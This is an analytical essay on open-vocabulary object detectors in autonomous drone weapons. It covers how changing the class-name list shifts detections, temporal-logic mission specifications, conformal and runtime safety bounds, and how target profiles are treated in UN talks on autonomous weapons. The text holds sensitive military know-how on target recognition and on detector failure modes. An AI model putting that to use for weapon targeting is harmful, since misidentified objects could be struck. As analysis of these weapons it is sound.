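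A takeover may happen because the vase gets the best remaining label when its own is unavailable, or because the missing word changes how the network represents the vase. To separate these causes, Zhang and colleagues kept the eight permitted labels fixed and added other names to the input text without allowing them as outputs. Adding names of objects in the image recovered 12.4 of the lost points on Grounding DINO-L, while adding the same number of names of objects not in the image recovered 0.65. Most of the loss on this detector therefore comes from the changed representation.

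The arithmetic of attention shows how this can happen. Let A be the weighted average that a region takes in, and suppose one name held a share a of the weight and contributed the vector V. If that name disappears, the remaining weights grow to fill the gap, and the average changes by

a / (1 − a) · (A − V).

If "tractor" held 80% of the attention weight for the region containing a tractor, the factor is 4, and the region's features move sharply away from "tractor" towards the other words on the list. Whether this raises the score for "truck" depends on the direction of the move. On Grounding DINO-L, a prediction that used the direction had a rank correlation of 0.94 with the measured score changes, compared with 0.71 for the share of attention alone. The formula is exact only for one attention step with everything else unchanged, and a detector has many attention steps.

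In Zhang and colleagues' remedy, a separate image model proposes up to eight names of things in the scene. The detector receives these names along with the operator's but can report only the operator's. Takeovers on Grounding DINO-L fell from 52 to about 10 per 100 unnamed objects, and the method recovered 79% of the lost AP50. On the large LLMDet, takeovers fell from 58 to 25.

Extra names can also cause the detector to miss objects. In one picture, it missed a real train when four train-related phrases, including "bullet train", were added, and detected it again when they were removed. The method therefore drops any proposed name that is closely related to one on the operator's list. This could be a problem for a drone looking for military trucks, because the objects it most needs to distinguish from them are other trucks, whose names the rule may drop.

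### Propositions that share a vocabulary

In LTL, the truth of "truck" at one step does not depend on whether "tractor" appears anywhere in the formula. With an early-fusion detector, it can. Suppose the software builds the vocabulary from the learned predicates in the mission, which is the natural way to do it, and the mission contains these two clauses:

G(engage → truck) ∧ G(tractor → ¬engage)

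Later the operators delete the second clause to simplify the mission. They reason that a tractor alone on the road is safe anyway, because it is not a truck and the first clause forbids an attack without one. In the logic they are right. The deletion newly permits attacks only at steps where a truck and a tractor are both in view. But it also removes the word "tractor" from the prompt, and the detector may now respond differently to the same image:

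| Names given to the detector | Possible report for a lone tractor | Does the mission permit an attack? |
|---|---|---|
| truck, tractor | tractor | No |
| truck | truck | Yes |

The deleted clause had been protecting tractors in two ways, and only one of them was visible in the formula.

The clause G(tractor ∨ ¬tractor) is true of every trace, so adding it to a mission doesn't change the logic, and a program that simplifies formulas would delete it. But the clause would add "tractor" to the detector's vocabulary. The same drone, with the same weights and threshold, could then attack different things under two logically equivalent missions.

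The proof about the controller still holds, because it covers every sequence of detector reports. But a confusion matrix describes the detector only with the vocabulary used in the test. A rate of false truck reports measured with "tractor" on the list may not hold once "tractor" is removed, so anyone who reviews a newly typed class needs to see the whole list. As the vocabulary grows, statistical calibration can fail for the same reason, according to work that Zhang and colleagues cite.

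Some detectors are largely unaffected by the problem. OWLv2, YOLOE and WeDetect compute their visual features without the text, and their AP50 changed by less than half a point with eight names instead of 80. HDINO-T and OV-DEIM-S do use the text but showed no clear loss either, so this design difference alone does not determine which detectors are affected. YOLO-World is a borderline case. Ruis and colleagues count it as late interaction, but Zhang and colleagues found that removing an object's name changed its internal features enough to raise takeovers by 12.8 percentage points. Its AP50 fell by only about one point.

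Even with OWLv2, one proposition can affect another if the software keeps only the best label for each region. When Zhang and colleagues removed an object's own name, the scores for the other names did not change, but takeovers rose by 24.7 percentage points because the winning label was gone. Comparing each name's score with the threshold separately, and allowing several labels per region, prevents this. A tractor that scores 0.6 for "truck" and 0.9 for "tractor" then makes both propositions true. "Truck" no longer depends on which other names are listed, but it is true of the tractor from the start, so the specification has to rely on its explicit prohibition on attacking tractors to protect the tractor.

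Designers who prefer early fusion could give the detector the same long list of names on every mission and let the formula use only some of them. Editing the formula would then not change the truth values. The list would still be finite, and changing it would affect every mission. Having another model propose names for each image, as in Zhang and colleagues' remedy, reduces takeovers but makes the truth value of "truck" also depend on which names that model proposes.

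If a general vision-language model replaces the detector, its results still depend on the list of names it is given. Zhang and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-VL either eight or 80 names, and in both cases allowed it to answer only with the same eight. Its F1 fell from 37.5% with the shorter list to 28.3% with the longer one, whereas the additional names had helped Grounding DINO.

### Seen from above

The omission experiments used mostly everyday photographs. *Do Open-Vocabulary Detectors Transfer to Aerial Imagery?* (Tsourveloudis, 2026) tested five detectors, without additional training on aerial images, on LAE-80C, which has 3,592 drone and satellite images with 86,558 labelled objects in 80 classes. With all 80 class names in the prompt, OWLv2 had the highest F1, at 27.6%. It found about a quarter of the objects, and more than two thirds of its detections were false.

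For Grounding DINO, Tsourveloudis also varied the prompt:

| Names given to Grounding DINO | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 80 classes | 11.1% | 0.3% | 0.5% |
| Only classes in the image, together | 69.7% | 3.1% | 5.9% |
| Only classes in the image, one at a time | 60.4% | 3.9% | 7.4% |
| Classes in the image, plus synonyms | 62.8% | 2.6% | 5.0% |
| Classes in the image, after "Aerial view of" | 92.6% | 2.3% | 4.5% |

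Prompting the detector with only the classes that were present, one at a time, improved F1 about fifteenfold. Tsourveloudis concludes that confusion between class names is the main bottleneck. That conclusion seems too strong, since the detector still missed 96% of the objects when the prompt contained only the right names. Unfamiliar viewpoints must account for much of the failure. These detectors learned mostly from ground-level pictures, and a car seen from directly above shows no wheels.

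Shortening the list helped Grounding DINO in the aerial test and hurt it in the ground-level omission test, but the two tests removed different names. The aerial test kept the names of every class in the image and dropped only the absent ones. Zhang and colleagues drew eight names without looking at the image, so they usually dropped the names of objects that were there. When they instead took the names from a caption of the image, which mostly mentions things that are present, the short list lowered Grounding DINO-L's score by only 0.09 points.

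This does not explain everything, because absent names did little harm on COCO but a great deal on LAE-80C. The class lists probably matter, since COCO's names are mostly distinct, while LAE-80C has "vehicle" alongside "passenger car", "small car" and "pickup truck", and treats working and unworking chimneys as separate classes. Closely related names can lower the score of a real object, as in the train example. The measures also differ. F1 at a fixed threshold drops to zero if all the scores fall below that threshold, even when their order, which determines AP50, has hardly changed.

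The best list would therefore name everything in the scene, avoid near-synonyms and leave out anything that isn't there. In the aerial test, the detector could be given the right classes because people had already labelled the images. An operator who sends a drone to find out what is on a road does not have that information.

Some evidence suggests that omitting class names matters for vehicles in particular. On a set of 250 images with five classes of vehicle, Zhang and colleagues gave the detectors only two of the five names per image. This lowered Grounding DINO-L's score by 5.5 points and the large LLMDet's by 7.7. Their one set of aerial images showed no clear effect, but it contained only 15 images, which is too few to tell.

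Results also varied greatly within the aerial collection. LLMDet reached an F1 of 0.53 on DIOR, whose images usually show a few clear objects. The running score dropped to 0.12 as the test moved on to FAIR1M, which has dense scenes and finely divided types of vehicle and ship. Because that score included the easier images, performance on FAIR1M alone must have been lower. A military user who tested a prompt on clear pictures of single vehicles would learn little about how it performs over a crowded depot.

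### Naming a target type in a military system

At least one defence laboratory, the Charles Stark Draper Laboratory in the United States, has built a research system for target recognition of this kind. *An Application-Agnostic Automatic Target Recognition System Using Vision Language Models* (Palladino, Gajewski and colleagues, 2024) describes how a user without technical training can define the target classes just before the system runs, with a few written descriptions, a few example images or both. The paper presents this as useful for unusual targets with little training data.

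Draper gives the example of a system picking out the one truck in a convoy that has a unique marking or logo. Doing this reliably would be valuable because it could narrow an attack to a single vehicle, but it depends on the kind of fine visual detail that open-vocabulary detectors have tended to miss. Example images may help when a phrase doesn't work, though the features that count as a match then depend on the network.

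Other public accounts describe giving orders to drones in words. This differs from naming a target class, because an order such as "search the valley" needs no new visual class. Defense One (2025) quotes Major General Clair Gill of the US Army as saying that soldiers can use large language models to tell a drone what to do. BAE Systems' *How AI can help frontline drone operators* describes a natural-language drone controller that the company is developing.

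Krishnan and Ting (2026), in *Drone-Megaddon 2026*, propose a design in which an operator types "follow the red sedan" and the software marks the matching car in the drone's video. A person inspects the marked object before the drone acts on it. The design is untested, and its worked example is search and rescue. Drones with target recognition are in use in Ukraine, but CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* describes the role of AI there as partial, covering tasks such as footage analysis, target recognition, tracking and navigation.

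None of these accounts confirms a fielded weapon whose operator can name a new target type in words. Krishnan and Ting note that the designs of defence platforms are mostly classified, so the lack of public confirmation is weak evidence that no such weapon exists.

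## Can the detector's errors be measured and bounded within the specification?

The Markov chain method estimates how often detector errors will make a mission fail, but in flight the drone still treats each detector output as simply true or false. Other methods let uncertainty about an image affect what the drone does, and some of them give a mathematical bound on how often it will be wrong.

### A probability inside the predicate

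The most direct approach is to replace "vehicle" with "vehicle with probability at least p". Kantaros, Kalluraya and colleagues (2020), in *Perception-based Temporal Logic Planning in Uncertain Semantic Maps*, did this for robots that map the objects around them while carrying out an LTL mission. Each object on the map has one probability distribution over its position and another over its class. One of their predicates is true if, for at least one object i,

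P(robot is within distance r of object i) · d_i(c) ≥ 1 − δ,

where d_i(c) is the probability that object i belongs to class c. The user chooses a separate δ for each predicate, and can therefore demand more certainty for some parts of the mission than for others.

The right threshold depends on whether the predicate is used to permit or forbid an action. If "ambulance" means "ambulance with probability at least 90%", then G(ambulance → ¬engage) doesn't stop the drone from attacking when there is an 80% chance that an ambulance is in view. A prohibition needs a low threshold, perhaps 1%, and a permission needs a high one. The predicate also applies to only one object at a time. If three objects each have an independent 4% chance of being an ambulance, there is about an 11.5% chance that at least one of them is, but a predicate with a 5% threshold would still be false.

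Kantaros and colleagues assume that the objects don't move, that the user knows in advance how many there are, and that errors in measuring positions follow a known noise model, though they discuss ways to relax some of these assumptions. For an armed drone, the most important requirement is that the class probabilities are calibrated, meaning that about 95% of the objects given a 0.95 probability of being a vehicle really are vehicles. If the true figure were 80%, someone who approved a threshold of 0.9 would expect at most 10 mistakes in 100 attacks on such objects, but there would be about 20. All 100 attacks would satisfy the formula, which refers to the map's probabilities.

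### A set of labels instead of one

Conformal prediction turns a model's scores into sets of labels and does not need the scores to be calibrated. Sundarsingh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Planning in Unknown Environments Using Conformalized Semantic Maps*, applied it to a ground robot that has to keep 4 metres from people, 2 from trucks, 1 from cars and half a metre from trees. The robot divides the ground into cells and combines its camera images into a probability for each class in each cell. The method then works as follows:

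1. Developers collect D calibration environments in which they know the true label of every cell.
2. For each environment they compute a score, the largest value of 1 − p(true label) over all cells, times and paths. One badly wrong cell is enough to make the score high.
3. They sort the scores and take the one at rank (D + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, where α is the failure rate they are willing to accept. Call this value ŝ.
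4. In a new environment, each cell gets the set of all labels with probability at least 1 − ŝ.
5. The robot plans as if each cell had the most cautious label in its set, which is the one with the largest safety distance.

If the new environment comes from the same source as the calibration ones, its score is equally likely to have any of the D + 1 ranks. The score is therefore at most ŝ with probability at least 1 − α, and in that case every true label is in its set. A robot that keeps far enough away for the label in the set that requires the most distance is then also far enough away for the true one.

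For the drone, suppose the developers have 19 labelled flights and accept α = 0.1. The rank is 20 × 0.9 = 18. If the 18th-smallest score is 0.85, a set contains every label with a probability of at least 0.15:

| Object | Military truck | Ambulance | Other | Label set | Cautious response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.03 | Military truck | May attack |
| B | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 | Military truck, ambulance | Hold fire |
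| C | 0.80 | 0.04 | 0.16 | Military truck, other | Hold fire |

With a plain threshold of 0.5, "vehicle" would be true for all three. Here the software makes "vehicle" true only if some object's set contains "military truck" and nothing else, and makes "ambulance" true if any set contains "ambulance". As long as every set includes the true label, "vehicle" has no false positives and "ambulance" has no false negatives. Under these two conditions, the proof about the controller also holds for the world trace. Under the method's assumptions, the mission formula would therefore hold in the world on at least 90% of flights.

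The number of labelled flights limits how small α can be. With 19 flights, any α below 0.05 requires the 20th-smallest of 19 scores, which does not exist, so the method must put every label in every set. A 1% failure rate requires at least 99 labelled flights, and a 0.1% rate requires at least 999.

Sundarsingh and colleagues calibrated their robot on 50 simulated environments and tested it on 61 more, each with a car, a truck, a person and nine trees. Because they couldn't check every possible path, they used ten paths in each calibration environment. They compared their method with two others. One treats the map's probabilities as correct and adds labels to a cell's set until their total probability reaches the target. The other uses only the most likely label for each cell.

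| Planner | Target | Every set contains the true label | Mission succeeds | Average path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conformal sets | 95% | 93% | 98% | 74.7 m |
| Conformal sets | 90% | 90% | 97% | 71.7 m |
| Conformal sets | 85% | 87% | 95% | 69.7 m |
| Probabilities treated as correct | 95% | 58% | 93% | 69.7 m |
| Probabilities treated as correct | 90% | 42% | 77% | 66.1 m |
| Probabilities treated as correct | 85% | 35% | 75% | 62.5 m |
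| Most likely label only | None | 10% | 66% | 48.9 m |

The 93% in the first row is slightly below its target, a shortfall that Sundarsingh and colleagues attribute to the limited number of environments and paths. Missions succeed more often than the maps are fully right because errors in many cells don't affect the route. Caution makes the robot's paths longer, and it would cause a drone to miss targets.

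The 58% overstates how badly the map's probabilities were calibrated, because that planner builds its sets cell by cell. Even perfectly calibrated 95% sets would often miss a label somewhere on a map with many uncertain cells. One failure is better evidence of poor calibration. A person stood partly hidden by trees, and the planner's set for that cell contained only "tree", so the map must have given "tree" at least the target probability. The conformal set contained "tree", "person" and free space.

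### Where the guarantee stops

The guarantee applies only if new environments come from the same distribution as the calibration ones. Sundarsingh and colleagues also ran tests with varying numbers of randomly placed trees, and with dawn and dusk light instead of midday light. At a target of 90%, the share of environments in which every set contained the true label fell from 90% to 80%, and mission success fell from 97% to 93%. Changing the trees had more effect than changing the light. Moving a drone to another region could easily change its environment more than varying the trees did.

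The list of classes is also fixed. If it has neither "tractor" nor "other", no prediction set can contain the right label for a tractor. *Conformal Inference for Open-Set and Imbalanced Classification* (2025) explains that standard methods can miss their coverage target when new labels appear, and are certain to miss it if the probability of a new label exceeds α. Adding "other" to the list would help if the calibration flights pass over tractors about as often as real missions do.

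The guarantee also doesn't cover objects that the sensor misses. The robot treats any cell within range that has no measurement as free space. An ambulance hidden under trees would therefore have no label set, and the drone's prohibition would not apply to it.

Another difficulty for a weapon is that the guarantee is an average over all flights, including those without an attack. With α = 0.05, it allows the set to omit the true label on 50 of 1,000 flights. If the drone attacks on only 60 of the 1,000, all 50 errors could be among those 60. This is a worst case, but the drone attacks only when the set contains a single label, and a set that small can easily omit the true one. Commanders probably care most about mistakes per attack, and bounding those would require calibration on situations in which the drone would have attacked.

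### Adding names after calibration

An open-vocabulary model adds another problem, because its operator can change the list of classes after calibration. In *Calibrate Once, Grow the Vocabulary*, Munim, Saiem and Adnan (2026) studied this in segmenters, which assign a class to each pixel of an image. They set a threshold so that on average at most 10% of pixels would have a label set that omitted the true label. They then increased the vocabulary from 150 names to 845 without changing the threshold.

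For four of the five models, the miss rate rose to between 13.8% and 15.4%, and it exceeded 10% in all 500 random splits of the data into calibration and test images. The fifth model, SED, produced larger label sets than necessary, with 8.8 labels per pixel where 5.3 would have been enough. *Does Marginal Coverage Guarantee Class-Conditional Safety for Zero-Shot VLMs Under Shift?* (2026) reports a related test of an image classifier, in which adding 750 names reduced the share of sets containing the true label from 90% to about 79%. With a different scoring rule, the share fell by at most 3.7 points.

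The segmenters fail because a label's score depends on the other names in the vocabulary, much as omitted names affect detectors. CAT-Seg, for example, keeps only the 256 best-scoring names for each part of the image. Removing this step from one version reduced its miss rate from 15.9% to 7.7%. The failure was hard to detect from the size of the sets. In another version, the sets grew only from 1.91 to 2.16 labels per pixel, but meeting the target would have required 3.47.

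Calibrating with the longest list of names anyone might need isn't a safe solution, because adding names can raise a score as well as lower it. Munim and colleagues calibrated SED with all 845 names and then gave it shorter lists that varied from image to image. In the worst case for each image, its miss rate averaged 18.8%.

One fix is to score each label against a fixed reference bank of names, 683 for most of the models, instead of against the operator's list. Adding or removing "tractor" then doesn't change the score for "truck". Two logically equivalent missions also no longer produce different detections, as long as the software compares each score with the threshold separately. The fix requires no retraining, and all five models met the 10% target on three benchmarks. CAT-Seg and SED needed at most one more label per pixel than after a fresh calibration. One version of CAT-Seg took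 3.7 times as long to run, which could be a problem on a small drone.

Detectors may be less vulnerable, since in three versions of Grounding DINO the old threshold still met its target when the vocabulary grew from 80 names to 1,204. The fix made these detectors about six times faster but cut their accuracy on the added classes from 24–34% to 15–16%.

Even with the fix, the guarantee covers only the original classes. In the test with 845 names, one model's threshold left out the true label for 34% of the pixels in added classes. Munim and colleagues can bound this rate if the labelled names are a random sample of all the names users may request. But benchmark labels mostly cover common things, and with those labels the miss rate for added names was still 18–22% on the calibration images. An operator who types in a rare type of missile launcher would probably face the same problem. About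 20 labelled images per name are enough to set a separate threshold with its own bound, though the sets become 1.8 to 3.6 times larger. Collecting those images removes much of the convenience of typing a phrase.

Recalibrating can restore the overall guarantee and still change what happens to individual objects. Sharma and Tapadiya (2026), in *Coverage Hides Churn*, added classes to image classifiers and recalibrated them. Across eleven settings, at least one of the old labels entered or left the prediction set on 53–90% of new images. The usual coverage figure misses this because it measures only whether the true label is in the set. For object B in the table, "ambulance" could drop out of the set after such an update, which would allow the drone to attack. Their remedy, PrefixCP, scores each class against the list of classes that existed when it was added. This keeps old decisions the same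 but makes the sets larger.

### One plan for several possible scenes

A planner can also choose actions that work for several possible descriptions of the scene. RoVLaP, from Azran, Navat and Keren's *Bridging Learned Visual Perception and Symbolic Belief-Space Planning via Probabilistic Grounding* (2026), takes the probability that a VLM gives to "true" for each fact. A "null" answer, for facts the image doesn't show, counts as 0.5. RoVLaP combines the facts into complete states, ranks the states by probability, and keeps the most likely ones until their total probability reaches a threshold θ. The planner then has to find a single plan that works from all of these states.

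Suppose a VLM gives 0.7 for "truck" and 0.2 for "ambulance", and the software treats them as independent:

| State | Probability | Attack permitted? |
|---|---|---|
| Truck only | 0.56 | Yes |
| Neither | 0.24 | No |
| Truck and ambulance | 0.14 | No |
| Ambulance only | 0.06 | No |

With θ = 0.9, the software keeps the first three states, and the drone must hold fire because an attack is permitted only in the first. With θ = 0.5, the software keeps only the first state, and the drone may attack.

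Azran and colleagues prove that the true state is among those kept if the errors in the individual probabilities add up to less than θ. This condition is hard to meet in a large scene, since with 40 facts and θ = 0.9, the average error must be below 0.0225.

They tested RoVLaP with GPT-4.1 on the household tasks from ViPlan, after removing information about hidden objects that the robot could not have seen.

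| Result | Tasks | VLM plans directly | VLM supplies true or false | RoVLaP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task solved | Simple | 20% | 40% | 87% |
| Task solved | Medium | 7% | 21% | 57% |
| Task solved | Hard | 33% | 0% | 67% |
| First plan valid | Simple | 47% | 40% | 67% |
| First plan valid | Medium | 0% | 50% | 50% |
| First plan valid | Hard | 11% | 22% | 22% |

In one task, the bowl the robot needed was inside a closed cabinet. RoVLaP opened the cabinet first, a plan that works wherever the bowl is.

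On the medium and hard tasks, RoVLaP's first plan was valid no more often than that of the system that used plain truth values. Its advantage on those tasks must have come later, when the robot took new images and revised its plan. A drone can't revise a strike, so the first-plan figures are a better guide to how much the method would help a weapon.

RoVLaP can also make a lasting mistake worse, because it combines the evidence from successive images as if they were independent. If the VLM gives a tractor a 0.7 probability of being a truck every time, RoVLaP's belief that it is a truck rises from 0.5 to 0.93 after three images and 0.99 after six. Azran and colleagues prove that taking more images eventually leads to a plan that works, but they assume that the VLM gives the right answer the higher probability whenever the fact is visible, which is not true in the tractor example.

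### Putting the question five ways

A VLM's answer can change with the wording of a question, so another method compares the answers to several wordings. *Robot Planning and Situation Handling with Active Perception* (Oloo, Altaweel and colleagues, 2026) turns each predicate into five questions with the same meaning, such as "Is the cup on the table?" and "Is the cup resting on the table surface?", and takes the majority answer as the truth value. If the answers are inconsistent, or the VLM classifies the view as insufficient, the robot moves to a viewpoint that the VLM suggests and tries again.

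In 100 trials with a real robot, this system completed 88% of its tasks, compared with 76% and 69% for two earlier systems. The earlier systems differed from it in other ways, so the voting accounts for only part of the gain.

The five answers can agree and still be wrong. If each answer had an independent 20% chance of being wrong, the majority would be wrong about 6% of the time. But a model that mistakes a tractor's covered trailer for a truck will probably do so every time, as it would across successive video frames, so the error rate stays near 20%. Moving the camera is more promising, since the trailer may look quite different from the side.

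The system also checks the result of each action. In a simulation with deliberate action failures, the robot completed 66.5% of its tasks with checks before and after each action, 53.0% with checks only after, and 41.5% with checks only before. For a weapon, only the checks made before firing can help.

### Checking the detector during the mission

Some researchers write separate specifications for the detector's output. Timed Quality Temporal Logic (TQTL) and its successors can refer to individual objects, their classes and their scores, which ordinary LTL cannot. A developer could require, for example, that an object labelled "ambulance" with a score above 0.6 still has that label in the next frame, unless it has left the image. *PerceMon* (Balakrishnan, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2021) presents a tool, connected to a driving simulator, that checks TQTL formulas while a detector runs. *Formalizing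 and Evaluating Requirements of Perception Systems for Automated Vehicles* (Hekmatnejad, Hoxha and colleagues, 2022) extends the approach to spatial relations and notes that some basic checks work without labelled data.

The ambulance rule only compares the detector's reports with each other, so it would catch a label that flickers between frames. A similar rule for "vehicle" would miss a tractor that the detector calls a vehicle in every frame.

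In *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic*, Kapoor, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) define predicates with reference images instead of class names. An engineer supplies the images, and a pretrained network turns them and the current camera image into vectors. A predicate is true if the current vector is close enough to one of the reference vectors. In their example, the distance threshold is 0.409 and the distances over four steps are 0.327, 0.374, 0.403 and 0.427, so the predicate becomes false at the fourth step. They use conformal prediction to choose the threshold. For a drone, reference images would replace the word "vehicle", and people could inspect them before a mission. Those people would still have to find out which other objects the network places close to the reference images. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that closeness between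 vectors may not match the distinctions a specification needs.

Other monitors look for unfamiliar images by checking whether new inputs are similar enough to the training data, as *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) describes. A drone could hold fire whenever its monitor raised an alarm, for instance over snow if all its training images showed summer fields. This is a sensible precaution, but the tractor error is of a different kind, because an ordinary tractor on an ordinary road may look familiar enough to pass the check and still get the wrong label.

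### Proofs about small changes to an image

Progress on proving robustness to small image changes has been slower for detectors than for simple classifiers. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, still call neural network verification an open problem, and *LipSSD* (2026) notes that formal verification of detectors does not yet work for large models and datasets. Bensalem and colleagues explain that the methods are limited either in how many neurons they can handle or in how many input values may change.

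The previous year's report, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025), describes a test problem based on the detector YOLOv2. To make the problem manageable, its designers replaced the main part of the network with a much smaller one and used images of 52 by 52 pixels. The property to prove is that, after any small change to the image, at least one box still identifies the same object with a score above a threshold.

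This property is close to the drone's rule for making a proposition true, which requires only one box. For "ambulance", it would be useful to know that small changes to an image can't make a detected ambulance disappear. For "vehicle", however, the attack clause needs protection against false positives, which this property doesn't provide.

A proof can also fail when the network is robust. *From Decoupled to Coupled* (2026), on networks that locate key points in an image, explains that this can happen because its method overestimates the possible outputs. Rounding also complicates verification, because many tools assume exact real arithmetic while the network runs with limited precision. Ladner and colleagues report that the classification of cases extremely close to the boundary can depend on the numerical details of how the network runs. A detector on a drone's onboard chip could therefore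 classify such a case differently from the same detector on the tester's computer.

### Whose labels the bound refers to

Calculating any of these bounds requires the correct label for each object. In the simulated tests, the software placed each object itself, so the correct labels were already available. Over a real road, people have to label the calibration images, which is slow. Munim and colleagues cite a figure of more than an hour and a half per image for labelling every pixel as one of 30 classes. The resulting bound applies to how often the detector's output agrees with the human labels.

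If the annotators label every canvas-covered lorry "military truck", including farmers' lorries, the conformal sets will contain "military truck" for most of those farmers' lorries, as the guarantee requires. If the sets miss an annotator's label on at most 5% of flights, and the annotators and the people who approved the mission disagree about at least one object on another 10%, the bound on misses for the target class as the approvers understand it is 15%. Nobody can estimate the 10% from the calibration data alone, because those data contain only the annotators' labels.

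Even careful annotators can mislabel a lorry, because whether it is a lawful target can depend on what it is being used for. Two identical lorries may be on the same road, one carrying ammunition and the other flour for a village. If the images show no difference, consistent annotators will give both the same label, and a detector that always agrees with them will be wrong about one.

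## Does a learned detector still apply a target profile that a human set in advance?

An army may attack a lorry carrying ammunition but not one carrying flour. A gunner who aims at a lorry has chosen that particular lorry. An autonomous weapon fires when its sensor readings meet a stored set of conditions, called its target profile. Defenders of such weapons can say that a person set those conditions beforehand, but when the weapon uses a learned detector, it is harder to say exactly what that person set.

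Richard Moyes developed the idea of target profiles in *Target profiles* (2019), a discussion paper for Article 36, a British organisation that promotes public scrutiny of weapons. Guns, artillery shells and aircraft bombs apply force at a place and time a commander has picked. Landmines, missile-defence systems and some guided missiles apply force to a kind of thing, wherever and whenever their sensors find it. Such a weapon needs a profile to link its sensor readings to the use of force.

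The profile can be very simple. An anti-personnel mine might explode under a weight above 10 kilograms, and an anti-vehicle mine under a weight above 150 kilograms. Moyes compares each profile with an "intended target set", which is another name for the target class. Armies lay anti-personnel mines against soldiers, but a child or a sheep can also weigh more than 10 kilograms. A narrower profile would exclude more children and sheep but also miss more soldiers, much as a higher score threshold does with a detector.

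Moyes argues that commanders need to know what falls within a profile, including things they don't want to hit. If a weapon homes in on the heat of vehicle engines, a commander who wants to destroy armoured vehicles has to know that family cars match too. If a mine is set to trigger at 10 kilograms, the commander can work out what will set it off by weighing objects. With a learned detector, the profile consists of the network's weights, the class list or prompt, and the score threshold. The commander can't tell which objects will match by reading these, so someone has to test the detector on images of those objects.

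The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) position paper *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (October 2025, updated and reissued in 2026) also defines autonomous weapons through target profiles. Under this definition, an autonomous weapon applies force in response to its sensors and a "generalized" target profile, such as the shape, radar signature or speed of a type of military vehicle. The weapon does not have to use artificial intelligence, so the definition includes mines.

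Any new rules will apply only to weapons that fit the rules' definitions. If choosing a type of target counted as choosing the target, a government could claim that people select the targets of nearly every uncrewed weapon, and the rules would cover almost none of them.

### The wording in the UN talks

States have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty that restricts particular kinds of weapon. Its Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) worked from a series of drafts called rolling texts. Aurel Sari (2026), a professor of international law at the University of Exeter, traces the changes in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*:

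| Date | What the weapon does without human intervention |
|---|---|
| 2019 | "identification, selection or engagement of a target" |
| August 2024 | "identify, select and engage a target", or support these tasks |
| November 2024 | "identify and/or select, and engage a target" |
| May 2025 | "select and engage a target" |
| 5 September 2025 (discussed) | "identify, select and engage a target", with a definition of identification |
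| December 2025 and June 2026 | "identify, select, and engage a target", with no definition of identification |

Joining the verbs with "and" narrows the definition, because a weapon falls outside it if a person performs any of the functions. Some delegations feared that a weapon would be exempt even if a person approved the machine's proposals without scrutiny. Others feared that a broader wording would cover missiles that armies already use lawfully.

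*Make It or Break It* (Varella, 2025) reports that on the last day of the September 2025 session of the GGE on LAWS, delegates discussed new ICRC wording for the definition of autonomous weapons. The wording defined identification as scanning an environment for potential targets and matching a person or object "against a pre-determined target profile". It added that a weapon still counts as autonomous if a human operator sets the parameters of the profile. The group's *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025), dated 18 December, kept the word "identify" and a version of the added sentence, but dropped the definition of identification.

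That definition would have been hard to apply to a learned detector. If the network's weights stay fixed during the flight, the profile is pre-determined in the sense that it doesn't change after launch. But the conditions in it came from training rather than from a person's decision, and possibly no one knows which visual cues they involve.

Dropping the definition also removed a loophole that could have exempted the weapons people control least. If identifying means matching against a pre-determined profile, a weapon that creates its own target categories in flight does not identify anything. It therefore would not have counted as an autonomous weapon under wording that requires all three functions.

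Under subparagraph 1A of the rolling text of 5 June 2026, a weapon stays within the definition if a human has determined a set of potential targets or their characteristics, but falls outside it if the people who plan, decide upon or carry out the attack determine the "specific target or group of targets".

An operator who gives a drone the class "military truck" has chosen a set of targets, so the drone is an autonomous weapon. If the operator marks one truck on a screen, the drone is not an autonomous weapon, because that truck is a specific target. A detailed phrase can fall between the two, as with Draper's example of the truck with a unique logo. The operator arguably has a specific target in mind, but the detector will accept anything that matches the description.

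So a drone with a learned detector falls within the June definition whether or not a human really set its profile. The definition does not settle how much the human has to know about the profile.

Delegates kept revising the wording. Israel's representative welcomed the addition of "with lethal force" to a newer draft, according to a UN transcript. In another UN transcript, the group's chair reported that the group had adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) called the adopted text a sufficient foundation for treaty negotiations, although the text did not reflect all the progress in the talks.

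The treaty's 128 parties, which can act only by consensus, met in November 2026 and did not agree to start those negotiations. They gave the experts 2027 and 2028 to "elaborate" an international instrument. Some countries had objected to the word "negotiate", the conference president told AFP (*Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact*, The New Indian Express, 2026). States will decide whether the text will be legally binding only after the drafting is over.

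Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) describes the dispute behind this outcome. Russia argued that existing law already governs these weapons, and the United States preferred voluntary norms. Most governments said the laws of war were not designed for automated targeting decisions, and campaigners counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. For at least the next two years, what a person must know about a target profile has to be settled under existing law.

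### Four parts of verifying a target

The main rule is in Article 57 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a treaty from 1977. Those who plan or decide upon an attack must do everything feasible to verify that what they attack is a military objective. Sari argues that this duty concerns the particular object and not its class. Establishing that rocket launchers are lawful targets does not help anyone decide whether the thing in front of the sensor is a rocket launcher or a lorry. He divides the duty into four parts:

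1. Gather information about the object and the situation around it.
2. Assess how reliable that information is.
3. Characterise the object legally, which means deciding whether it is a military objective and whether the law permits an attack on it.
4. Individuate the target, which means confirming that the weapon is about to strike the same object that the earlier steps concerned.

In a planned NATO operation, different people do this work over days or weeks. Analysts find a possible target and collect intelligence on it, and others check its quality. Headquarters staff then decide, with legal advice, whether the target is lawful. Just before the attack, the crew makes a "positive identification", which matches the intelligence on the target to a real object.

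The duty takes more than one step and continues until the strike, because the facts can change. In an example from the British manual, an enemy headquarters stops being a military objective once the unit moves elsewhere.

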